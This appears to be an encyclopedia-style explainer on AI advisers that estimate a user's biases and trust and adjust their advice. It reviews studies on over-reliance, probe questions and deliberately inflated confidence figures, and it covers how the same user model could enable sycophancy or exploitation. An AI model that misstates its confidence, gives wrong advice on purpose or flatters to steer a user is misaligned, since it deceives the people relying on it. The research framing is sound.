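# AI advisers that predict a user's biases and adjust their advice

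## What an adviser that models its user's biases is

Some AI advisers estimate how the person they are advising is likely to go wrong, and adjust their advice accordingly. An adviser's user model is its estimate of how a particular person judges, decides and responds to advice. A bias here is a systematic difference between the person's judgments and a stated benchmark, such as the correct answer or the person's own considered goals. The subject is part of the wider field of AI-assisted decision-making, in which people make decisions using software's recommendations, in areas such as medical diagnosis, finance and court rulings.

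A diagnostic aid may give the same diagnosis to two doctors, one who trusts it too much and one who trusts it too little. The first is likely to accept the diagnosis even if it is wrong, and the second is likely to reject it even if it is right. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both failures among medical doctors who diagnosed written cases with a simulated aid. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise. The groups were small, about 20 doctors with 30 cases each, and the figures pool cases across doctors, so part of the gap may reflect differences between doctors rather than changes in each doctor's trust.

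Radiologists vary similarly in how often they accept an AI tool's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged, and others accepted nearly all of them. Large differences remained after five years of use.

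### The advice-taking arrangement

Most experiments in the field follow the same steps. A person studies a case *x*, such as a patient's symptoms, that has a correct answer *y*, and makes an initial decision *h₀*. The AI then shows a recommendation *a* with a confidence *c*, say 85%, and the person makes a final decision *h₁*. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, 20 of which asked for a decision before showing the advice.

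The initial decision makes it possible to see what the advice changed. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Srinivasan and Thomason turn each into a fraction, and count only the cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI (*h₀* ≠ *a*):

- Over-reliance rate = cases with *a* ≠ *y* and *h₁* = *a*, divided by all cases with *a* ≠ *y*.
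- Under-reliance rate = cases with *a* = *y* and *h₁* ≠ *a*, divided by all cases with *a* = *y*.

Suppose a doctor at first disagrees with the aid on 30 cases, and the aid is wrong on 10 of them. If she switches to its answer on 3 of those 10, her over-reliance rate is 30%. If she keeps her own answer on 5 of the 20 cases where the aid is right, her under-reliance rate is 25%.

Other definitions of over-reliance give different counts. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person over-relies whenever her final decision matches a wrong recommendation, even if she had already reached the same wrong answer alone. A view that Schemmer and colleagues put forward in 2023 excludes such cases and measures only whether people switch to correct advice after a wrong initial answer, and whether they keep a correct initial answer when the advice is wrong. Ten studies in the review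 used each view, so an over-reliance figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cases it includes.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite evidence that asking for *h₀* can itself reduce over-reliance, because it makes people decide before they see the advice. Laboratory rates of over-reliance may therefore understate the problem in places where the advice comes first, as it did with the radiologists' tool, which moved a flagged scan to the top of the queue under a bright orange alert.

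In the hospital data, radiologists rejected 30% of flagged clots in the first year after the rollout and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that this drop could reflect learning or growing deference to the machine. Without *y*, agreement rates cannot show whether under-reliance fell or over-reliance rose.

An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason built a calibrated aid by drawing a confidence level *c* at random between 50% and 95%, then making the recommendation correct with probability *c*. They also tested an overconfident version on laypeople answering science questions. It displayed *c* but was correct with a lower probability. The doctors used the calibrated aid, and their decisions still varied with their trust even though the confidence figures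 were accurate.

A doctor can sometimes accept wrong advice without being biased. If she follows a calibrated aid whenever it shows 90% confidence, she will adopt a wrong diagnosis one time in ten, but each decision may still be sound. The warning sign of bias is that she accepts more wrong diagnoses when she trusts the aid more, although the aid has not changed.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI decide more accurately together than either does alone. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two reasons why a team may fall short of it. The first is that the team may lack the potential. If the AI is far more accurate than the person and the two tend to err on the same cases, the team will not outperform the AI even if the person uses its advice perfectly. The second is that the potential exists, but the person relies on the AI in the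 wrong cases. A user model can help with the second problem but does little for the first.

### Biases about the case and biases about the advice

Some biases affect people's decisions whether or not an AI is present. Anchoring pulls an estimate towards the first number a person sees. Sunk costs keep people putting money into a failing project because they have already spent so much. Optimism leads people to underestimate how much time and money their plans will take. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a report from a behavioural-science consultancy, describes how an assistant might respond to such biases. When a user searches only for reasons to buy a company's stock, the assistant could ask whether they would also like to see the risks. When a user dwells on what they would lose from a change, it could offer to estimate the gains. These decisions often have no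 known correct answer, so the benchmark is the person's own considered goal. If that goal is to save steadily for retirement, a run of enthusiasm for risky stocks counts as a departure from it.

Biases in using advice, which arise only once there is an adviser, are consistent patterns of over-reliance or under-reliance. Experts are commonly said to under-rely and novices to over-rely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites radiology research in which experienced readers more often ignored correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices more often followed wrong advice. The hospital data fit this pattern poorly, since Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relation between a radiologist's experience and agreement with the tool. Agreement is not the same as correct reliance, but the finding suggests that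 seniority is a poor substitute for observing how a particular user responds to advice.

Both sorts of bias can affect a single decision. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia and dismisses an AI adviser's correct finding of a clot shows both under-reliance and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An adviser that models only her under-reliance might add more support for its own recommendation, whereas one that also models her fixation on pneumonia might ask which symptoms pneumonia fails to explain.

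### The loop, and what the system can adjust

An adviser of this sort repeatedly observes the user, predicts how the user will respond to each form of advice it could give, chooses one, records what happens, and updates its user model. The adviser in *Adjust for Trust* was a very simple version. Its user model was a single number, the trust that participants reported on a scale from 0 to 10 after learning the correct answer to each case. If the last report was 4 or lower, the adviser added an explanation supporting its recommendation. If the last report was above 8, it added reasons why the recommendation might be wrong.

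Outside the laboratory, it is harder for an adviser to update its model of the user. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, which leaves both them and the system without an outcome to learn from. Observing the user may also fail to reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves, for a formal model of users, that a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in a different one. For example, a doctor who keeps overruling the aid may distrust it without reason, or may see patients on whom it performs badly. When a bias depends on what the user currently believes, active intervention can distinguish between these explanations, so the system can also use its advice to test the user.

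The system has several things it can adjust:

- The recommendation. If the system expects the user to discount its advice, it could recommend something other than its best estimate.
- The stated confidence, which it can raise, lower or leave out.
- The timing. Advice can come before or after the user's own decision, or only on some cases.
- The explanation, which can give reasons for the recommendation, reasons against it, or the bare evidence.
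- The questions it asks, for instance whether the user has considered an alternative.

An adviser that changes its stated confidence to improve the user's final decision gives up calibration, which changing only the timing of its advice does not require. For example, a system might show 70% when its calibrated estimate is 85% because it predicts that this user will overreact.

### Where the idea came from

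Interest in adapting advice to the person grew with evidence that people often make poor use of AI recommendations that are simply handed to them. By 2020, several experiments had found that the AI alone would have done better than the person using its advice, as Steyvers and Kumar recount. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, mostly on systems older than generative AI, and measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the second result depended on which partner was stronger. When the person was stronger, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone, and when the AI was stronger, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

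Generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Those comparisons come from only 54 experiments, whose results varied widely. The two analyses establish that the combination falls short of the better partner, but not that adapting the advice to each person would close the gap.

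*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) proposes that AI should model human biases. It sorts 20 of the roughly 200 biases that psychologists have catalogued into five stages: how information reaches people, how they interpret it, what value they attach to things, what they recall, and how they decide. An AI system could observe a person's behaviour, detect a bias at one of these stages and help to reduce it. According to the paper, telling people about their biases is generally not enough, and different people respond to different techniques, from simple awareness to social support or competition, so the system should choose the most suitable one for each person. Casinos, advertisers and makers of addictive apps had long used biases against people, and Gulati and colleagues wanted technology to move "from manipulation to collaboration". The paper is theoretical and does not test these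 proposals.

### Why researchers who supervise AI care

Developers train AI models partly to produce outputs that human raters prefer. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists reasons why raters may err systematically, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Adding more raters does not average out an error that they share. AI assistants could help raters keep AI in check, and the agenda includes the question of whether people tend to ignore such help (under-reliance) or follow it slavishly (over-reliance).

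In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, after telling them that it was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two studies, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human in the loop.

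Jain and colleagues tested assistance on a real supervision task, checking the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Working alone, an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, but people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. When people judged those 280 with the help of evidence the AI had found, and the AI judged the rest, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%, a case of complementarity. People over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. As the raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help did harm. The experiment varied the help between groups and didn't model individual raters, but the change with practice is a reason to do so, because help that suits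 a beginner can hold back the same person later.

An estimate of raters' biases can also be used directly in training, without advising the rater. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to the reward model, which learns from human feedback which outputs to reward. Its training data contained three biased responses for every unbiased one. On one dataset, the reward model found the correct answer about 2% of the time when the raters' level of rationality was assumed to be fixed, and 67.6% of the time when the method let that level vary.

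The same user model can serve different purposes. Suppose it records that a doctor gives way whenever the aid shows a confidence above 90%. A system built to correct her could pair such figures with a reason for doubt. A system built to please her could learn from the same record when she would rather hear agreement. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing or flattering at the expense of good advice. A system built to exploit her could attach a high figure to the test its maker profits from. The tables in *BIASeD* include questions about both countering a bias and using it, such as whether AI could learn to identify decoys (poor options that make a neighbouring option look better) and whether it could learn to place them effectively. Even correction raises a question of legitimacy, since the doctor may not know that the aid treats her differently from her colleague.

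## How a system infers a person's biases

An adviser can learn about a user's biases by giving a questionnaire, studying past decisions, offering deliberately wrong advice, asking how much the user trusts it, or reading what the user writes. Some of these methods predict behaviour well, but showing that the behaviour is a bias is harder.

### Questionnaires

The Need for Cognition scale is a questionnaire that measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who score low on it might be more likely to over-rely on an AI, since checking its advice takes effort. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) gave people four questions from the scale and a ten-question personality test before they solved puzzles with an AI's help. In the first experiment, which had 147 participants, those who over-relied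 more scored significantly lower on Need for Cognition and on openness to experience, but neither difference was significant among the 526 participants in the second.

The second experiment did find that over-reliers scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider opinions other than one's own. The first experiment had not measured this, and nobody yet knows whether the link will hold up better. Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people's answers to questions about trust in AI did not predict their reliance. They suggest that over-reliance may depend on the task, the form of the help and how willing the person is to engage that day, rather than being a stable trait. If so, a questionnaire filled in once can give a system little more than a first guess at whether someone will over-rely.

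### Records of past decisions

A system with access to a user's past decisions can fit a model to them. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, built one that predicts a person's final decision from the case and the AI's assistance. They asked 202 online workers to judge whether patients had diabetes, using six facts such as age, body mass index and blood glucose. One group worked alone. The others had help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, in one of three forms:

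- an immediate recommendation, with the AI's confidence;
- a delayed recommendation, which appeared after the person had made an initial decision;
- an explanation only, which highlighted the two most influential facts but did not reveal the AI's answer.

The model starts with how people decide alone. It gives each fact in the case *x* a weight, and a logistic function turns the weighted sum *w·x* into the probability that the person answers "diabetes":

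P(diabetes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w·x*))

Li and colleagues estimated a range of plausible weights from the group that worked alone, and then treated the AI's help as a change in those weights. For an immediate recommendation *a* (+1 for diabetes, −1 for no diabetes) with confidence *c*, the weights become

*w* + *a·c·δ*

The system fits a separate value of *δ* for each person. This value measures how strongly recommendations move that person, and it is negative for someone who tends to move away from the AI's answer. The model predicts "diabetes" if the new probability, averaged over the plausible weights, is above 50%.

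Suppose the weighted sum for one user and one patient is −0.4, which gives a 40% chance of answering "diabetes". The AI then recommends "diabetes" with 90% confidence. If *δ·x* is 0.8 for this user, the sum rises by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, from −0.4 to 0.32, and the probability rises to 58%, so the model predicts she will switch to "diabetes". For a user with the same starting point but a *δ·x* of 0.3, the probability rises only to 47%, and the model predicts he will keep his answer.

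The other two forms of help need small changes. When the recommendation is delayed, the system has already seen the person's initial decision, so it discards the weights that would not have produced that decision. It then uses one shift for cases where the AI agrees with the person and another for cases where it disagrees. When the AI gives only an explanation, a number between 0 and 1 sets how much emphasis the person puts on the highlighted facts.

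Li and colleagues fitted the model to half of each person's 30 decisions and tested it on the other half. It predicted 80.0% of final decisions correctly with immediate recommendations, 82.5% with delayed ones and 71.5% with explanations only, compared with 76.8%, 81.2% and 72.8% for the best standard machine-learning method in each case. The model was therefore slightly more accurate with recommendations and slightly less accurate with explanations. Its main advantage is that it needs little data from a new user, because it already contains an estimate of how people in general decide and only has to learn *δ*. However, it treats each decision separately, so it cannot represent a user who loses trust after a run of bad advice.

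Following an AI this accurate is often sound, so a large *δ* is not in itself a bias. Li and colleagues also gave people a three-question test of whether they go with their first intuition or stop to reflect, and found that immediate recommendations influenced the reflective people more than the intuitive ones. They suggest that reflective people may have noticed how accurate the AI was. A system can detect over-reliance only from what the user does when the AI is wrong, and in ordinary use it can rarely identify those cases at the time.

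### Probe questions

A probe question gets around this problem, because the system already knows the answer and gives wrong advice on purpose. Swaroop and colleagues tested the method on participants who played a doctor and had to treat as many aliens as possible in a 20-minute shift. For each alien, the participant had to work out which medicine to prescribe from a list of symptoms and that alien's own rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended a medicine before the participant answered on some puzzles, recommended one afterwards and let the participant change their answer on some, and gave no help on others. Outside the probes, it recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

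During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle, starting with the third, was a probe. Swaroop and colleagues then calculated each person's over-reliance rate for that period, which was the share of suboptimal recommendations the person accepted. They split the participants at the median and labelled the half with higher rates over-reliers.

Two probes, which took six minutes on average, were enough to put 92% of participants in the correct half. Adding response times, overall agreement with the AI, Need for Cognition or openness did not improve the prediction. In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used two probes to choose each person's form of help. This improved accuracy for over-reliers but not for the others.

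Easy probes worked significantly better than hard ones. Most people are tempted to accept the AI's wrong answer on a hard puzzle, so accepting it reveals little about the individual. On an easy puzzle, a person who makes some effort will usually notice the mistake. Swaroop and colleagues also expected probes to work better when the advice came first, since people who had already solved the puzzle would be less likely to accept a wrong answer. They found no significant difference, and easy probes with the advice second did slightly better than the other combinations.

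The second-best medicines helped to show how people were using the AI. Someone who only checks whether the recommended medicine works will reject a wrong one but accept a second-best one, while someone who ignores the AI will seldom choose either. In the second half of the first experiment, the participants who were not over-reliers accepted 58% of second-best recommendations and 22% of wrong ones, which suggests that many of them were checking.

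The 92% figure probably overstates how well probes would work in practice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because the split puts half the participants in each group. More importantly, the over-reliance rate that the probes predicted was measured over the same ten minutes and included the answers to the probes. At the average pace, a participant answered about 14 puzzles in that time, of which 3 were probes. If each form of help came up equally often, only about 3 of the other 11 would have carried a recommendation that was not the best. The probes therefore made up around half of the puzzles that determined the over-reliance rate. Swaroop and colleagues also don't describe testing the prediction model on participants whose data had not been used to build it.

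Two probes are also a coarse measure. A user who accepts wrong advice half the time has a one-in-four chance of rejecting it in both probes and being classified as careful. The median split labels half of any group as over-reliers, even when everyone in the group is very careful.

Probes, which give wrong advice on purpose, take time away from real work, which is why Swaroop and colleagues did not use more of them. On a real patient, a probe that fooled the doctor could lead to the wrong treatment, so a hospital would have to use invented or closed cases. Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors would know if a patient was fake, and they might then check the advice more carefully than usual. Probes could also change the behaviour they measure, because users who found out that the AI had misled them might trust it less afterwards, even when it was right. The participants never found out,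 because they got no feedback during the shift.

### Reported and estimated trust

A system can ask users how much they trust it, as Srinivasan and Thomason did after every case. They compared each rating with what the user did the next time the user and the AI disagreed. Users switched to the AI's answer more often after higher ratings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 in three settings. Higher trust also correlated with more over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These figures compare average rates at each trust level, so one person's rating predicts that person's next decision less well than the correlations suggest.

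Few users would tolerate a question about trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate the ratings from the history of the interaction. They set up five methods using 45 sessions of 30 cases each, and tested them on 30 further sessions. One method keeps a running score *T*, which rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong:

new *T* = *r·s* + (1 − *r*) × old *T*

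Here *s* is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest case counts. With *r* = 0.3, a single error lowers a score from 0.5 to 0.05.

| What the estimate uses | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five cases | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
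| Running score of the AI's successes and errors | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same score, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression that predicts each change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged moments that were real with the share of real moments that the method flagged. A perfect method scores 1. None of the five methods scored above 0.5, so a system that relied on them would often step in at the wrong moment or fail to step in when it should.

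Three of the methods use only the AI's own record, so they give the same estimate for every user who has seen the same sequence of recommendations, whether that user was unbothered by the errors or lost trust after the first one. A probe records how the individual responds. This may be part of why probes did so much better, but they also had the easier task of sorting people into two halves, while the other methods had to track a feeling that changes from case to case.

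### Cues in conversation and general models of choice

A chat assistant can also use the user's words. The Behavioural Insights Team proposes an assistant that would use separate tools to analyse those words in real time for signs of bias and stress. To find out how accurate the resulting guesses about the user's state of mind are, researchers would need to compare them with an independent measure, such as the same person's answers to probe questions. The words can mislead, because a user who asks only for reasons to buy a stock may have spent the previous evening reading about the risks.

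Language models can also predict choices in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, takes an ordinary-language description of an experiment and predicts what a participant will choose. The experiments range from risk-taking and reward learning to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Even a critical response, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports that Centaur outperformed existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

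Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur, like human observers, predicted human players' moves in simple games better than moves generated by an equation. He took this as a sign that the model had picked up something important about human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and that a model of this kind could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data that no human produced. The game result does not settle the dispute, because Centaur was trained on human choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that does not think can behave like one that does, so matching people's behaviour does not show that a model thinks as they do.

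An adviser may not need a theory of the mind if its predictions are good enough, but critics have also questioned Centaur's predictions. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Critics in Science (2025) said that it recalled too many digits and responded at superhuman speed. An adviser built on such a model might overestimate how much of a long explanation its user will remember.

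Even a model that predicted every choice correctly would not show which choices were mistakes.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a bias

If a woman keeps all her savings in cash, a system that has only her account data cannot determine why. She may be overestimating the risk of a market crash, which would be a bias. She may care far more about certainty than about growth, which would be an unusual preference. Or she may know that she is about to lose her job and will soon need the money.

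Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a goal *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is everything that turns the goal into action, including the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any such pair, there is an opposite person who has the reverse goal, −*R*, and a planner −*p* that always pursues the reverse of the goal it has. The two reversals cancel out:

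(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A system can't tell from behavior alone whether a person wants to be healthy and acts effectively, or wants to be ill and consistently does the opposite of what would make them ill. Both people would behave identically in every situation, so watching for longer does not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has strong cards and can lose only if Bob holds one unlikely pair, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She decides to call, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. There are two explanations:

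- Alice wants the money and judges by the odds. She expects to win, so she calls.
- Alice wants to charm Bob by letting him win and judges by his confidence. She expects to lose, so she calls.

Choosing the simpler explanation does not rule out the opposite person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the goal and the planner. The opposite person is about as simple as the original because the description needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that a person wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she wants whatever she is doing at each moment, and so has no biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic explanation would be more complex than these because it would have to specify the strength of every bias.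 For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

To infer a person's biases, a system needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which it cannot get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about who is being irrational. In some advisory tasks, the assumption is easy to make. For example, a doctor almost certainly wants the right diagnosis, so if she accepts a wrong one, the system can treat it as a mistake.

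Probe questions rest on the same assumption, which is less secure than it looks. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, over-reliers reported putting less effort into the puzzles. Participants earned a flat $7, and only the top performers received a $3 bonus, so some may have decided that checking the AI's answers was not worth the trouble. The researchers would still have counted this preference about effort as over-reliance.

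Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming a particular bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a system to imitate how a person plans while inferring the person's goals. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, to make the planner learnable, they had to replace an exact planning method with an approximate one, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that systems would need both data and existing knowledge about human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

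If a system knows someone's bias, it can learn more about that person's goals. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole no matter which of two rewards is worth more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her move shows which reward is larger. The inference works only if the observer already knows she is an optimist.

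Changing what a person believes can also help separate the explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she then calls only when she will win, the natural conclusion is that she wants the money, though even this relies on assumptions about how she reasons.

### Messages that reveal a bias

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, work out how to choose messages that reveal one particular bias, the tendency to stay too close to what one already believed. They measure it with a number *b* between 0 and 1:

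new belief = *b* × old belief + (1 − *b*) × correct belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the correct belief. A person with *b* = 0 updates to exactly that belief, and a person with *b* = 1 does not update at all.

A person's choices can reveal *b*. In one of their examples, a bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. You draw one at random, flip it and get heads. The chance that it is the fair coin is then about 36%, and the chance of heads on the next flip is 76%. You can pay $1 to flip it again and receive $1.40 if it lands heads. The bet gains 6 cents on average. If you care only about the average and still refuse, you must believe the chance that the coin is fair is at least 46%, so your *b* is at least 0.75.

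To test whether *b* is above or below a chosen level, the system needs a message that would leave a person with exactly that level undecided. Suppose a doctor believes that 20% of a group of patients have a clot, and treats a patient if she thinks the chance is above 50%. To test whether her *b* is above 0.25, the system uses cases with a known diagnosis and tells her its reporting rule in advance. It will report "clot likely" for every patient with a clot and for one in six of those without, and "no clot" for the rest.

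Under that rule, a patient with a "clot likely" report has a 60% chance of a clot. A doctor with *b* = 0.25 would estimate the chance at 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%, and would be indifferent between treating the patient and not. If the doctor treats the patient, her *b* is 0.25 or less, and if she does not, it is 0.25 or more. The "clot likely" report comes up in one case out of three, so the test takes three cases on average. By repeating the test with other levels, the system can narrow down her *b* to any precision within the range it can test.

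That range has an upper limit. If this doctor's *b* is above 0.625, she will not treat the patient even if the system tells her that a clot is certain, so the system cannot distinguish a *b* of 0.7 from 0.9. Chen and colleagues give an exact condition for when a test is possible and an efficient way to find the best rule when there are more actions and states of the world. They also prove that a system gains nothing by changing its rule during a test.

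This method is more transparent than a probe question because the doctor knows how the system chooses its messages, and "clot likely" has its stated meaning. The system still withholds information about the patient, so the method suits training or closed cases better than live ones.

The work is theoretical, although Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people updated their beliefs in roughly this way. The formula covers people who react too little to evidence. Describing a user who reacts too strongly to advice would require a *b* below zero, which the model does not allow.

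The method also assumes that the system knows what the person believed beforehand and what she wants. Chen and colleagues conjecture that detecting the bias is impossible without that knowledge. For example, a doctor who leaves a patient untreated after a "clot likely" report may be slow to update her beliefs, may have started from a lower estimate because she has seen few clots, or may worry more than her colleagues about the side effects of treatment.

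## Choosing what to recommend from a prediction of the user's response

An adviser that can predict how a user will respond to each message it might send can choose the message that leads to the best decision. From the user model, the system estimates how likely the user is to make each decision *d* after each message *m*. From its own evidence about the case, it estimates how good each decision would be, U(*d*). The value of a message is then

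value(*m*) = Σ P(*d* | *m*, user) × U(*d*)

where the sum runs over all the decisions the user might make. The system sends the message with the highest value.

If the user shares the system's goal and weighs advice perfectly, no message leads to a better decision than an honest report of the evidence. For other users, the most accurate message may not lead to the best decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that designers often focus on predicting outcomes without modeling how their algorithms will affect human decisions.

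### A worked example in odds

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a doctor estimates from a patient's symptoms that the chance of a clot is 30%, or odds of 3/7. An AI reads the patient's scan, which would justify a probability of 80%, or odds of 4, for someone who started from even odds. If the scan and the symptoms are independent evidence, multiplying the two odds combines them correctly, giving 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, or a probability of 63%. A doctor who treats whenever the chance is above 50% should treat this patient.

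This doctor, however, gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight. The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, so halving it means taking the square root of the odds, and she multiplies her prior odds by 2 instead of 4. She reaches odds of 6/7, or a probability of 46%, and wrongly decides not to treat. If the system shows her 94% instead of 80%, the displayed odds are about 16. She then multiplies her prior odds by the square root, 4, and arrives at 63%. In general, a user who gives the advice a weight *w* reaches the right answer if the system displays the true odds raised to the power 1/*w*.

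The table compares her with a colleague who gives the AI full weight and adds a second patient whose symptoms suggest only a 10% chance of a clot.

| Estimate from symptoms | Correct answer | Half weight, shown 80% | Half weight, shown 94% | Full weight, shown 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 46% | 63% | 87% |
| 10% | 31% | 18% | 31% | 64% |

With the first patient, the inflated figure makes the colleague too confident, but he still makes the right decision. With the second, it leads him to treat when he should not. The correction requires knowing the weight, a quantity like the *δ* that Li and colleagues estimated for each person. The displayed figure is also no longer calibrated, and a doctor who finds out that the figures are inflated may discount them even more.

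More than one message can be best under the formula. Any figure from 85% upwards would persuade the half-weight doctor to treat the first patient, so 85% and 99% are equally good if only that decision matters. A designer who also wants the doctor to end up with an accurate belief has to include that goal in U.

### Changing the displayed confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this kind of adjustment on people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. They then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

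Nearly 7,900 answers from 246 people went into a model of how users respond. One part predicts whether a person will move the pointer at all, which happened about half the time, and the other predicts how far. The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers:

displayed log-odds = *α* × true log-odds + *β*

The log-odds here are those of the recommended answer. The doctor's example corresponds to *α* = 2 and *β* = 0. The search produced a large *β*, so even a weak recommendation appeared with considerable confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues took this as a sign that people get little use from advice below a certain level of confidence.

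They then gave new participants either the original or the altered figures, with 50 people on each task. Among Americans, the altered figures improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for recognising cities from photographs. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009).

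These tasks favoured pushing people towards the advice. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone about 64%, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. In simulations, the gain fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Every participant also got the same adjustment, including those who already gave the advice enough weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a system with a precise model of an individual could tailor the adjustment, and would sometimes need to display less confidence instead of more. They accept that their altered figures can mislead users, and describe the method as currently unsuitable for practical use.

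### Training the adviser around its users

Designers can change which cases the AI is most accurate on without changing the confidence it displays. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) starts from the finding that people tend to follow an AI when they are unsure of their own judgment. In its model, a person adopts the AI's answer only if her confidence in her own judgment is at or below some threshold. The AI's accuracy therefore matters only in those cases, and training should concentrate on them.

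The threshold varies between people and from moment to moment, so the method weights each training example by the probability that the person's confidence, *C*, will fall below the threshold. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the weight is 1 − *C*. An image that people are 90% sure about gets a weight of 0.1, and one they are 40% sure about gets 0.6.

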